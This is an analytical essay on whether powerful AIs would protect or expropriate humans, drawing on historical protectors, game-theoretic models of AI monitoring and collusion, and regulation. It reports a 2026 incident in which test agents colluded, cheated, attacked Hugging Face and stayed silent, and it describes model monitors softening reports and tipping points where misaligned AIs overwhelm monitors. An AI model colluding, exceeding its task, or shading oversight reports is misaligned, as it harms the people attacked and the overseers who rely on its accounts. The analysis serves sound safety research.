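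Barnett answered that even extortion would probably leave people no worse off than if AI had never existed, because AI would create so much new wealth. He thought people could still retire comfortably, though he acknowledged that he had not fully defended this view. In Mohseni's model, new wealth can reduce the share that people need for such a retirement. But an AI that wants more resources and does not care about people will not leave them even that smaller share if they add nothing to its output and nobody can penalize it for taking everything.

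## Does protection last when the protector no longer needs the protected?

An AI that cared about people might leave them a share even if they added nothing to its output. Nobody has seen an AI in that position, but human rulers and officials have faced a similar one when the people they protected no longer brought in much money, or when somebody else wanted those people gone. Some of these protectors gave up or changed sides. But Britain spent sixty years trying to stop a slave trade it could have profited from.

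### Why patience can favour removal

The patient ruler in the example, with a b of 0.9, did not plunder because taking 50 a year was worth 500 to it. Suppose the ruler can now clear the people off the land and earn 60 a year from sheep. That is worth 60/(1 − 0.9), or 600, so the ruler does better by removing the people.

More patience makes this worse. Removal brings an extra 10 a year, worth 10/(1 − b) in total, so the ruler would spend up to that amount on it. That limit is 50 when b is 0.8, 100 when b is 0.9, and 500 when b is 0.98. So the patience Thompson expects of a superintelligence would help people only while they yielded more than whatever could replace them.

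The sheep are a threat to the people because both need the same land. If the ruler could collect 50 from the people and 60 from the sheep at the same time, it would keep both. If people bring in nothing but nobody else needs their land, the ruler is more likely to neglect them and stop paying for their guards.

A ruler may also care about its people. Let v be the yearly income it would give up to keep them. If they pay 50 in taxes and the land would earn 60 without them, the ruler keeps them as long as v is at least 10. If their taxes fall to 5, v must be at least 55. When taxes are 50 and the land would earn less than that without them, a ruler who cares and one who doesn't behave the same way, so an observer can't tell them apart.

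### The English Jews and the king's revenue

Perhaps 3,000 to 5,000 Jews lived in England in the mid-thirteenth century, among about 4 million other people. The Church forbade Christians to lend at interest. Christians had increasingly driven Jews out of other trades, and Jews came to dominate lending. Koyama (2010), in *The political economy of expulsion*, argues that the ban limited the number of lenders and kept their profits high, and that English kings protected Jews in order to tax those profits.

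In March 1190 attackers massacred the Jews of York, apparently so that they could burn the records of what they owed. A chronicler wrote that Richard I was furious at the insult to his authority and the loss to his treasury. In 1194 his government made lenders record every loan and keep a copy in an official chest, with two Christians and two Jews holding the keys, so burning a lender's house would no longer cancel a debt. A royal office, the Exchequer of the Jewry, also made borrowers repay. But the king could see from these records exactly how much each lender could afford, and he could demand a tallage, a tax he set himself, whenever he liked. Unlike his barons, the Jews had no soldiers to hold him to his promises, and the law treated them as his property.

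In the 1230s a tallage was usually about £3,000, and the Jewish community had several years to pay. Then Henry III ran short of money for his wars and his relatives, and Parliament would not grant him new taxes. He demanded £13,333 in 1241 and £40,000 in 1244, together nearly eighteen times the usual amount. Lenders had to call in loans early or sell them cheaply to courtiers, who then took the land borrowers had pledged. Many smaller landowners came to hate the system. When civil war broke out in the 1260s, rebels massacred Jews in London, Canterbury and other towns, and destroyed the loan records.

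Henry had behaved like a ruler with a low b, and the Jewish community never recovered its wealth. He also stopped Jews from leaving. Koyama points out that the right to leave would have limited what Henry could take, as the chance to move to a rival did in Thompson's second game.

Henry's son, Edward I, found better sources of income. In 1275 he agreed to ban Jewish lending at interest in return for a tax on wool exports. In 1290, after six months of negotiation, Parliament granted him a tax worth £116,346, the largest that any medieval English king received, and he ordered all Jews to leave England by 1 November.

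Koyama thinks Parliament insisted that Jewish lending end permanently, and that only expulsion could convince it that Edward would not allow the lending again. Edward was known for breaking promises, and in 1285 he had considered making the lending legal again. While Jews remained in the country, he could go back to taxing them without Parliament's consent. The expulsion made his promise to Parliament believable, but it harmed people who had no part in the bargain.

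Edward gained little directly from expelling the Jews. He gave the best houses to supporters and never collected most of the £20,000 that borrowers still owed. Koyama concludes that the Jews were still worth more to him than what he took from them. But Parliament had offered him a tax worth much more, on condition that they stop lending. This was also collusion, since the landowners who agreed to the tax belonged to the same class as many of the debtors and rebels the king had been protecting Jewish lenders from.

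Other historians put more weight on religion. Sophia Menache traces the spread of the lie that Jews murdered Christian children, and Kenneth Stow argues that kings came to see Jews as a threat to a holy kingdom. Robin Mundill thinks an illness in 1287 made Edward more devout. Koyama replies that the hatred was much older than the expulsion, and that a crown that only wanted to be rid of Jews would have let them leave and would not have taken converts' property. This is a good answer for the 1250s but a weaker one for 1290, because the crown stopped taking all of a convert's property in 1280, and Edward's aims may have changed.

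Rulers expelled Christians as well as Jews. *Banishing Usury* (Dorin, 2015) found that from the mid-thirteenth century rulers across western Europe repeatedly banished foreign moneylenders, most of them Christians from northern Italy. But when Edward I expelled England's Jews in 1290, he kept the Riccardi, the Italian bankers who managed his wool tax and to whom he owed £110,000. *Edward I and the Expulsion of the Jews* (Ovrut) describes the expulsion as a deliberate political act by a far-sighted government.

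These explanations are more compatible than the dispute suggests. Tolan counts the rebels' debts and the rumours about Jews among the causes, and both help explain why so many people wanted the expulsion. The king's finances help explain why he stopped resisting them. Nobody knows the exact terms of the bargain with Parliament, so Koyama's account of it is a reconstruction.

France followed a similar course. *Jewish Communities, Conditional Toleration, and Rent-Seeking* (Johnson and Koyama, 2019) describes how soldiers surrounded every Jewish home there on the morning of 22 July 1306. A later king let Jews return after about a decade, and another expelled them in 1394. The phrase "conditional toleration" suits this policy because the crown protected Jews only while doing so served its interests.

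### Officials called protectors

English kings protected Jews for revenue, but some empires appointed officials whose stated job was to protect the weak. *Protection and Empire* (2017), edited by Lauren Benton, Adam Clulow and Bain Attwood, is a history of such arrangements. According to the publisher's summary on Legal History Blog (2017), empires used protection to extend their authority over new subjects, and sometimes made weaker parties pay for safe conduct. An official protector could therefore serve the empire even if he did little for the people in his care.

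In 1516 Cardinal Cisneros, the regent of Spain, named the priest Bartolomé de las Casas Protector of the Indians, on a salary of 100 gold pesos a year. Las Casas was to report on how settlers in the Caribbean treated native people, and to advise the friars Cisneros was sending to govern there. He could not punish settlers or free labourers, and within about a year he was back in Spain to complain. Disease, forced labour and violence nearly wiped out the native people of Hispaniola within a few decades.

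The settlers on Hispaniola badly needed native labour, which made them more dangerous to the native people. They held their workers under grants that the next governor might cancel, so they had little reason to keep those workers alive for the long term. Las Casas tried to reduce the need for native labour by proposing that settlers import slaves, including Africans, a proposal he later bitterly regretted.

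On the mainland the office lasted longer and did more. The crown had its own reasons to defend native communities there, since it collected tribute from them and feared that settlers would grow too powerful. From the 1590s Mexico had a special court for native people, with salaried lawyers, funded by a small yearly levy on native households. Communities used it often and sometimes won cases against Spaniards. The court survived until 1820, just before the crown lost Mexico and the tribute. This fits Olson's theory, because the crown had an encompassing interest in these communities as long as it ruled them.

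Under pressure from opponents of slavery, the British government created a Protector of Slaves in 1824 in Trinidad, which had no elected assembly that could refuse. The Crown appointed the protector and set his salary, and he could not own a plantation. He attended trials that involved slaves, heard their complaints and helped them buy their freedom. The order that created the office also banned the flogging of women and made owners record punishments. But the protector's assistants in the countryside were often planters themselves, and a slave whose complaint failed could be punished for making it. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) reports that campaigners found that rules of this kind did not make planters in the British West Indies treat slaves any better. The office regulated slavery without threatening it, and Parliament voted to abolish slavery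 in 1833.

The Port Phillip Protectorate, in what is now the Australian state of Victoria, had a harder task. The British government set it up in 1838, after a parliamentary committee condemned the way settlers treated native peoples across the empire. A chief protector, George Augustus Robinson, and four assistants were to live among Aboriginal people, learn their languages and defend them from violence. The protectors had the powers of magistrates. But New South Wales, the colony that then governed the district, had to pay them, and landowners in its legislature cut the budget.

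Courts would not hear Aboriginal witnesses, because non-Christians could not swear the oath. So even when a protector found out who had committed a killing, he could seldom prove it. In 1843, after an assistant protector had investigated, a jury acquitted three settlers of killing Aboriginal women at a camp. The protectors did hand out food and medicine, and they left detailed records of the violence. But like the UN's unarmed observers, they could rarely punish the abuse they saw.

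Settlers in Port Phillip wanted grassland for sheep and had only limited use for Aboriginal workers, which makes the district a real case of the replacement example. Estimates vary, but its Aboriginal population probably fell by about four-fifths in the twenty years after settlers arrived in 1835, through disease, killing and the loss of land. The colony closed the protectorate at the end of 1849. In 1869 Victoria gave a new board, set up to protect Aboriginal people, control over where they lived and worked and the power to take charge of their children.

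### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain's campaign against the Atlantic slave trade is the hardest case for the view that protectors act only out of need. Between 1791 and 1805, British ships carried 52 percent of the enslaved Africans taken across the Atlantic, and British colonies, which relied on slave labour, grew more than half of the world's sugar. Parliament banned the trade for British subjects in 1807, and the navy then spent decades trying to stop other countries' slave trading.

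Kaufmann and Pape estimate that ending the trade cost about 5,000 British lives, mostly through disease, and nearly 2 percent of national income a year from 1808 to 1867:

| Source of loss | Share of national income, yearly average |
|---|---|
| Slave trade, including supplies to slave traders | 0.55% |
| Lower exports to the British West Indies | 0.54% |
| Dearer sugar for British consumers | 0.24% |
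| Lost business carrying sugar | 0.23% |
| Lower exports to West Africa | 0.17% |
| Compensation to slave owners | 0.09% |
| Lost customs revenue | 0.08% |
| Naval, diplomatic and legal work against the trade | 0.05% |
| Published total | 1.78% |

(The items actually add up to 1.95 percent. The published total is what they come to without the exports to West Africa.)

Suppressing the slave trade accounted for less than a thirtieth of the total cost. Most of the rest was income that Britain gave up by no longer profiting from slavery. That part is harder to measure because it depends on how much sugar and trade Britain would otherwise have kept, and some of the losses might have come anyway. Still, even the money spent on suppression, the smallest item, helped protect people who had nothing to offer Britain in return.

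Kaufmann and Pape looked for a hidden benefit to Britain and found none. Trade with Africa in other goods did not grow as some campaigners had promised. The naval bases in West Africa were far from the important sea routes. By the late 1830s, cutting off Cuba's and Brazil's supply of slaves would have helped hardly anyone in the empire except West Indian planters, who had lost their political influence. The exception is the period until 1814, when Britain was at war with most of the slave-trading nations and would have attacked their ships anyway.

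The campaign's main supporters were Protestant Dissenters, members of churches outside the Church of England, such as Methodists, Baptists and Quakers. They believed that God would punish the whole nation for slavery, and they associated it with the corrupt aristocracy and official church that kept them down at home. Kaufmann and Pape argue that these beliefs, more than any sense of duty to humanity in general, made them willing to pay. Their motive was moral, but their main concern was the state of England. Many abolitionists knew little about African cultures and had even less respect for them.

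Dissenters never came close to a majority, so motive alone would not have been enough. After the electoral reform of 1832 they made up about a fifth of voters. The two main parties were only 4 to 16 percentage points apart in elections from 1835 to 1857, so either could lose power by offending them. In 1841 the government tried to end the duties that kept slave-grown sugar expensive in Britain, and it fell when 33 of its own members of parliament deserted it. Kaufmann and Pape call such an alliance a "saintly logroll", in which politicians adopt a moral cause because they need the votes of people who will not compromise on it.

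British governments needed the voters who cared about enslaved Africans. Those voters had a great deal of leverage over Parliament, while the Africans it was protecting had none. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes Gwee and Tan's study of the parliamentary votes on whether to end the naval patrols. The study found that ideology was the main factor explaining support for the patrols. This is useful evidence because the members were all voting on the same national expense, though some may have adopted the ideology their voters wanted.

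The Dissenters' influence had limits. Protecting sugar grown by free workers had cost British consumers more than £5 million a year, and in 1846, after a popular campaign for free trade, Parliament removed the protection. Brazil and Cuba then grew more sugar and bought more slaves. By the late 1840s slavers were shipping more than 78,000 people a year from West Africa, close to the record. In the replacement example's terms, Britain's v was above zero but less than the value of cheap sugar.

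The navy could not stop the trade while other countries refused to let it search their ships. From 1811 to 1850, slavers carried an average of about 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade. The largest change came in 1850, when British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships, and Brazil gave way. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes from the campaign that liberals should use force sparingly and think harder about alternatives. Kaufmann and Pape nonetheless credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 percent of the trade.

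The same movement also helped create the Port Phillip Protectorate. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who led the fight in Parliament to free Britain's slaves, chaired the committee that condemned the treatment of native peoples. Both efforts came from Britain in the same decades, and probably from much the same convictions. But the government in London commanded the navy, while settlers controlled the money and the juries in Port Phillip. Parliament also paid slave owners £20 million to accept abolition. Nobody offered the settlers anything to leave the grassland alone, and the protectors could not force them to.

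Kaufmann and Pape chose the campaign against the slave trade because it was the most expensive moral campaign they could find, so it shows what is possible, not what usually happens. For comparison, wealthy countries gave an average of 0.23 percent of national income in aid without commercial conditions between 1975 and 1996. Norway, the most generous, gave about 0.81 percent.

### Telling need apart from values

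These protectors were all human, so the evidence about their values applies less directly to AI than the evidence about their need for the protected. Any agent that wants income can work out that 60 a year is better than 50. The Dissenters' willingness to pay came from their churches and their resentments at home, whereas an AI's would have to come from its training. Developers might give it a much higher v than British voters had, or fail to give it any. Edward and the settlers harmed other humans despite being human themselves, so fellow feeling is an uncertain defence even where it exists.

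Britain gave up nearly 2 percent of its income. That would fall well short of the 10 percent that people need in Mohseni's main example of his leverage condition, though it would be enough if they needed only 1 percent. Britain also had to keep this up for only sixty years, while people living under a superintelligence might depend on its good will indefinitely, through every change that it or its developers made to its goals.

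Historians could separate the effects of need and values more cleanly by finding cases where only one changed. If a new tax or a failed crop made a protected group less valuable while beliefs about it stayed the same, a loss of protection would point to need. The wool tax of 1275 comes close, but hostility to Jews was rising at the same time. If only beliefs changed, a change in protection would point to values instead. Kaufmann and Pape suggest further cases, including British and Dutch efforts to stop the burning of widows in Asia and the Allies' decision not to bomb Auschwitz.

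With AI, researchers can run the experiment themselves. They could give a system a goal that conflicts with a person's interests, then increase what it would gain by harming the person until it does so. The person would be useful to the system later in some trials but not in others. Suppose that future usefulness is worth 50 to the system and harming the person would gain it 40. Sparing them would be no evidence that the system values them apart from their usefulness, because it would spare them even if that value, v, were zero. If harming them would gain it 60 and it still spares them, v is at least 10. If the person has no future use to the system and it still turns down 60, v is at least 60.

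Today's systems still depend on people during this experiment. Developers can retrain or delete a system that behaves badly, so one that suspects a test has a selfish reason to spare the person, whatever it must give up to do so. Bengio and colleagues' worry about an AI that hides its goals while it is weak applies here. The result would mean most if the system believed that nobody could ever find out or respond, but more capable systems will be harder to convince of that.

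## Would powerful AIs restrain one another for the sake of humans?

An AI that cares nothing about people might still leave them alone if other AIs would punish it for robbing them. Hendrycks's AI Leviathan would organize that punishment on purpose. Some people expect the punishment to arise by itself once many AIs compete and own property they want to keep. Their opponents expect those AIs to agree to divide people's property among themselves.

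### One thief against everyone else

Suppose a hundred equally strong AI systems run companies. If one tries to seize people's power stations, it faces the other 99, as well as governments whose own AIs specialize in stopping such attempts. If AIs enter today's economy gradually, they will start under property law that already covers humans, and they would have to agree on new rules to leave humans out.

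But the 99 also have to act. Suppose the theft makes everyone's property a little less safe, so that each of them loses 1, and stopping the thief costs 20. Stopping the thief is worthwhile for the group, which would otherwise lose 99, but an AI that did it alone would spend 20 to save 1. Governments deal with this by taxing everyone and paying guards. Like Genoa's podestà, the guards stay loyal only if their pay is worth more than anything a thief could credibly promise them.

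If the AIs rob people together, only humans are left to oppose them. Suppose people own 100 and there are ten equal AIs. An AI that tries to take everything for itself has to fight the other nine, but if all ten take part, each gets 10. People could break up the plan by paying one AI more than 10 to warn them, provided the warning came in time to act on. If each AI is 95 percent likely to keep quiet, and each decides independently, a plan stays secret about 60 percent of the time with ten members and less than 1 percent of the time with a hundred. But copies of one model would not decide independently, and a hundred copies that reason alike might all talk or all keep quiet.

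### Why rivals might agree at humans' expense

*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* argues that AIs could conspire even if they were hostile to one another. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) Its example is a tribe whose land two hostile colonial powers both want. The tribe offers to help one power trap the other in return for protection. The offer is reasonable, but the two powers talk to each other much more often than either talks to the tribe. The power that received the offer hints at it to its rival to gain a small advantage in another dispute, and the rival then outbids the tribe. People would be in the tribe's position if AIs could negotiate faster and in more detail than humans could follow.

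A critic replied in the comments that AIs with some human values would have more in common with one another than fully misaligned AIs would. The AIs with some human values could form a coalition around human interests, while the misaligned AIs would unite only because they had to, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War. This would help people only if enough AIs had such values and their coalition was stronger.

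Rival powers have sometimes divided a weak country and sometimes preserved it. Russia, Prussia and Austria distrusted one another but divided Poland among themselves between 1772 and 1795. In 1896 Britain and France agreed to leave the centre of Siam, now Thailand, independent as a buffer between them, though both took land around its edges. AIs that run in the same data centres may not need humans as a buffer. Computing power and electricity are also easy to divide, which would help AIs keep the peace with one another and share what they take from people.

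### A game in which players can read one another's rules

In the dictator game, a standard experiment in economics, one player decides how to divide a sum of money and the other has to accept the result. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) lets the dictator first read the other player's strategy, a short text that states how that player would behave as dictator. A language model reads both strategies and determines whether the dictator's strategy requires splitting the money equally or taking everything. Each strategy plays both roles against every strategy, including a copy of itself. A player that takes everything as dictator may therefore get nothing when the other player is dictator and has read its strategy.

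Glass values an amount v at ln(1 + v), so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. A dictator who splits 60 equally gets 30, worth 3.43, and one who takes everything gets 60, worth 4.11. By taking everything, the dictator gains only 0.68 in value, while the other player loses 3.43.

An innocent is a player that always shares. Glass calls a strategy protective if it treats each player as that player would treat an innocent. It shares with anyone who would share with an innocent, and takes from anyone who would rob one. A thief gains 0.68 from each innocent and loses 3.43 to each protector, which is about 5.07 times as much. Robbing innocents therefore pays only if

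innocents robbed > 5.07 × protectors.

A single protector makes it unprofitable to rob five innocents, but not six.

Unlike the clans that the podestà defended, the innocents need no power of their own for this to work, but the thief must need something from the protectors. Glass's protectors also profit from punishing, because they keep the whole sum when they refuse to share, whereas real protectors usually lose something by stepping in.

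The ratio of 5.07 comes from diminishing returns. If an AI valued every extra unit as much as the last, it would gain 30 by robbing an innocent and lose 30 to each protector, so robbery would be worthwhile as soon as innocents outnumbered protectors. An AI with the insatiable goals that Mohseni describes might value units this way. People could also greatly outnumber protective AIs, though fewer protectors would be enough if each controlled much more than a typical person did.

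### When protectors and enforcers punish each other

Glass ran a tournament with nine strategies. Chivalry was the protective one, and Generous was the innocent:

| Strategy | Whom it shares with | Robs Generous? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Players that would share with it | No | 59.055 |
| Cooperation coalition | Cooperative players that refuse to share with selfish ones | Yes | 59.005 |
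| Chivalry | Players that would share with an innocent | No | 57.651 |
| Conditional cooperator | Players that share only with those who reciprocate | Yes | 56.298 |
| Anti-exploiter | Players that seem cooperative or kind | No | 55.621 |
| Universalizability | Players whose copies would share with one another | No | 55.621 |
| Intelligence | Players whose choice depends on whom they face | Yes | 52.864 |
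| Generous | Everyone | No | 48.076 |
| Selfish | Nobody | Yes | 40.432 |

Selfish came last because only Generous shared with it. Cooperation coalition almost won. It gained 3.38 by taking from five players that Mirror shared with, but lost 3.43 because Chivalry refused to share with it. Taking from one more player would have put it ahead of Mirror.

The coalition robs Generous because Generous shares with thieves as well as honest players, which makes theft more profitable. If players like Generous died out, thieves would have nobody to live on. Chivalry takes from the coalition because it sees the coalition as robbing innocent players. The two strategies agree about how to treat thieves, but they take from each other because they disagree about how to treat the thieves' victims. AIs could similarly enforce strict rules against theft while deciding that helpless people are part of the problem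 because they give in to any AI that threatens them.

Glass then simulated populations in which successful strategies became more common. When selection was strong, the populations settled into one of two stable states. In the first, Mirror, Cooperation coalition and Conditional cooperator each made up about a third of the population, and the innocents almost disappeared. In the second, Generous survived at about 17 percent, protected by Chivalry at about 19 percent. Roughly 80 percent of 2,000 random starting mixtures led to the first state.

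Chivalry could prevent this only if its initial share exceeded about 10 percent plus 1.3 times the coalition's. If the coalition started at 20 percent, Chivalry needed about 36 percent. Concern for total welfare did not help the innocents either. Once about 11 percent of the people choosing strategies wanted to maximize everyone's total payoff, only the state without innocents was stable. Total welfare is nearly the same in both states, so people who care only about the total have little reason to protect the innocents.

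These results come from nine written strategies totaling about 500 words, and adding one more could change which ones do well. The choice of judge mattered less, since two other language models agreed with the tournament's judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 96 to 98 percent of the 81 decisions. But the players cannot lie about their rules, and the tournament bans secret handshakes that would let allies recognize one another, so the game leaves out the kind of conspiracy that pessimists worry about most.

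### Sparing the weak in case someone stronger appears

Glass introduces the game with two civilizations that meet in space, one far more advanced than the other. The advanced one could rob the other, but it might someday meet a civilization stronger than itself. Suppose strong parties follow a rule of treating a weaker party at least as well as it treated those weaker than itself. The rule would then allow a stronger civilization to rob one that had robbed the weak.

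Suppose an AI could gain 10 by robbing people but would lose 1,000 if a stronger party later punished it. It does better by sparing them if it thinks the chance of punishment is above 1 percent. The threshold is low because the possible loss is so much larger than the gain.

The rule against robbing weaker parties can sustain itself, because anyone who breaks it becomes a legitimate target. Universal robbery can also sustain itself, because restraint brings no reward if the strong rob the weak regardless of what the weak have done. The rule can also break down if one AI knows it is the strongest there will ever be, since it could rob anyone safely. The next strongest would then expect to be robbed however it behaved, so it would have no reason for restraint, and neither would any party below it. For the rule to last, even the strongest party must suspect that someone stronger may exist.

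Today's AIs have good reason to expect stronger ones, since developers keep building them. This supports Barnett's hope for a norm against harming less capable agents, at least while progress continues. A superintelligence that controlled all further AI development might have no stronger agents to fear except aliens, and so less reason to support the norm.

The AI might also imagine a stranger that attacks regardless of the AI's record. If taking people's resources raised the AI's chance of surviving such an attack by 2 percentage points, and it had 1,000 units of value to lose, robbing them would be worth an extra 20 units. The argument for restraint therefore depends on which kind of stranger the AI thinks is more likely, and it has almost no evidence about either.

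Humans might not qualify for protection under the rule anyway, because they kill tens of billions of farm animals a year. A superintelligence that judged humans by how they treat weaker creatures could conclude that it was free to treat humans the same way.

### When the monitors come from the population they watch

In Mohseni's model, misaligned AIs spread unless they lose at least as much to penalties as aligned AIs give up for humans. Penalties that large are harder to ensure when AIs police one another and some of the monitors are misaligned. Let h be the share of its resources that an aligned AI leaves to humans, q the probability that monitors catch a misaligned AI when all the monitors are aligned, and s the fraction of its resources that a caught AI loses.

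The monitors come from the same population, and the misaligned ones catch nobody. If a fraction z of all AIs is misaligned, the chance of being caught falls to q(1 − z). Misaligned AIs then lose an average of sq(1 − z), which is less than h once z passes

1 − h/(sq).

If q is 0.5, s is 0.4 and h is 0.1, this tipping point is 1 − 0.1/0.2, or one half:

| Misaligned share of AIs | Chance of being caught | Average penalty | Given up by aligned AIs | Misaligned share then |
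|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 16% | 10% | Falls |
| 50% | 25% | 10% | 10% | Stays the same |
| 60% | 20% | 8% | 10% | Rises |

Misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than half of the population and take over if they make up more. More generous aligned AIs are easier to displace. If they left people 15 percent, the tipping point would fall to 25 percent, and if they left 20 percent, any misaligned variant could spread. A population of AIs could also pass the tipping point overnight, because a company can replace millions of copies of one model with another in a single update.

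Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population. In this example, if outsiders caught half of all misaligned AIs no matter how common those AIs became, the average penalty would stay at 20 percent and misaligned AIs would always die out. The outsiders could be humans, if they can still detect abuse, or AIs that developers train and update separately.

His result also assumes that misaligned AIs never report one another, but a selfish AI might do so for a reward. With the numbers above, if misaligned monitors report more than half as often as aligned ones, the chance of being caught never falls below 25 percent and misaligned AIs cannot take over. People could try to raise the reporting rate by rewarding AIs that report and penalizing those that stay silent. In this model, aligned monitors are not essential if misaligned ones gain enough by reporting one another.

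### The attack on Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 gave some evidence about how often AIs report one another. OpenAI was testing AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. The agents began sharing messages without permission, helped one another cheat, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Three investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

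About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary by one of the investigators (Greenblatt, 2026). Newsbeast's *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους* reports that many agents recognized that the attack was outside the scope of their test and that, with few exceptions, they joined anyway. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer based on the investigation, reports that at least twenty agents questioned whether to take part in the attack or in other cheating. Three considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of them tried.

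The silence of all 1,200 agents is evidence about two models from one company, so it shouldn't be counted as 1,200 separate decisions. One unreleased OpenAI model accounted for most of the activity, and Greenblatt estimates that a second, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5 percent. If the agents had been independent and each had had a 1 percent chance of raising the alarm, the chance that all of them would stay silent would have been only about 6 in a million.

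It is also weak evidence about how rivals with conflicting goals would behave. OpenAI had given these agents hacking problems to solve and had not asked them to watch one another. Greenblatt reports that agents most often joined the attack to find out how the automatic scoring worked, and only rarely seemed to want to deceive humans. But some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that other agents could learn something. One of them wrote, "We should obey collective," according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). This is a worry for anyone who hopes to play AIs off against each other, because an agent willing to fail for the sake of others may not respond to a personal reward for reporting them.

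### How models judge other models

The investigators had too many records to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They did not notice it lying, but were not confident that they would have caught it. In one case, a model they used for the analysis described an agent's deceptive proposal to change Hugging Face's code without making the deception clear. When they asked another copy to review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the agent's behaviour sound too worrying. Perhaps neither copy meant to protect the agent, but both made its conduct look better than it was.

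Controlled experiments have found that models tend to favour work like their own. In 2024 Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found that language models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognizing their own writing favoured it more. In 2025 Shashwat Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges preferred answers from models similar to themselves. They also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, so different monitors may increasingly miss the same problems. This bias towards similar models makes models less reliable as monitors, though it doesn't necessarily mean they would hide a similar model's crimes.

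Glass describes a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde and colleagues, in which models that reasoned better were quicker to betray a partner they would meet only once. Such a model might betray people, but other AIs would also be unable to rely on it in a plot against them. Glass suggests that the model might cooperate if it could read its partner's strategy. If so, making AIs transparent to one another could help them work together against humans as well as on humans' behalf.

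### Measuring whether AIs would report a thief

To find out whether rival AIs would protect people, researchers could give two models conflicting goals and let one take resources from a person. The other model could report the theft, ignore it or accept a share, and researchers could vary the share and the reward for reporting. If a model turned down a share worth 40 and reported the thief for a reward of 20, something other than the reward would be worth at least 20 to it. Researchers would also need to compare copies of one model with models from different companies, since the Hugging Face agents came from a single developer.

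The most useful comparison would vary whom the thief was likely to rob next. In half of the trials, the second model would learn that the thief robs anyone it can, and in the other half, that it robs only humans. Hanson expects AIs to defend people's property because they need the same law for themselves, while Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could easily make an exception for humans. If models reported thieves much less often when only humans were at risk, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares. If they reported equally often in both cases, they might be worried that the exception would spread to them, or they might care about people. Repeating the trials with unfamiliar AIs as the victims could help separate these explanations, because a model that was worried about itself should defend those AIs too.

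Researchers could also use such trials to estimate r by giving some models selfish goals and comparing how often they and aligned models reported thieves. About 200 trials would measure a reporting rate near one half to within 7 percentage points. The models might behave well only because they suspected a test. In a 2023 paper on controlling untrusted AI, Ryan Greenblatt and several colleagues proposed planting harmful examples in the work that a monitor checks. A monitor that cannot tell which examples are planted has to report every harmful one or risk being caught. That gives it a reason to be honest while humans can still replace it, but the experiment would not show what it would do once they no longer could.

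## Can human regulators and auditors act as the protector?

People may not need AIs to watch one another if governments can inspect and punish the companies that build them. Regulators already act as a third party between AI developers and the public, much as they do between banks and depositors. The developer is the stronger party, and a regulator can fine it or keep its products off the market.

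A regulator standing between AI systems and humans can act only through the developer. An AI that owns nothing has nothing to lose from a fine, though that would change if AIs could own property, as Salib and Goldstein propose. For now, the regulator has to give the developer a reason to control the AI.

Fining a developer for what its AI does works only if the developer can control the AI. Suppose an AI will escape unless its developer installs safeguards, and an escape brings an expected fine of $300 million. If the safeguards cost $100 million and always work, the developer buys them. If they work only one time in five, they reduce the expected fine by just $60 million, so the developer does not buy them. It would buy them if the expected fine were above $500 million, but the AI would still escape four times in five. An even larger fine would give people more protection only if it persuaded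 the developer not to run the AI at all.

### What regulators can do now

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union (EU), has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The maximum fine is 3 percent of the provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

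The Commission's first case arose from the attack on Hugging Face and three break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act covers only models already on the market, and these were still in testing. A Commission official answered that the rules do not apply during testing but do once a model gets out and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*.

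The Commission received the companies' replies on 24 November and had imposed no penalty by early December, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. Regulators can still fine a company a year later, but by then an AI that had really escaped might be out of reach.

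The United States has relied on voluntary promises from AI companies. On 29 September the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Each company is to monitor its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor and report to an independent committee of its board. The accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. In December the companies agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026).

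Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company in September to hosting third-party evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

| Arrangement | How it finds out about abuse | What it can impose | Who controls the inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Company reports, requests for information, its own evaluations | Fines, loss of market access | The Commission |
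| White House accord | Internal teams and outside auditors | No penalty | The company, which hires the auditor |
| Hosted evaluators | Access inside the company | No penalty | The company, which can withdraw its invitation |

### Whether governments want to act

The American government has little wish to punish AI developers. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Trump called the administration's accord with the companies "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it, and he still opposes federal legislation (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). American sites were among those that AI agents attacked in 2026, and the government could become more willing to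 punish developers if agents do more damage to the government itself.

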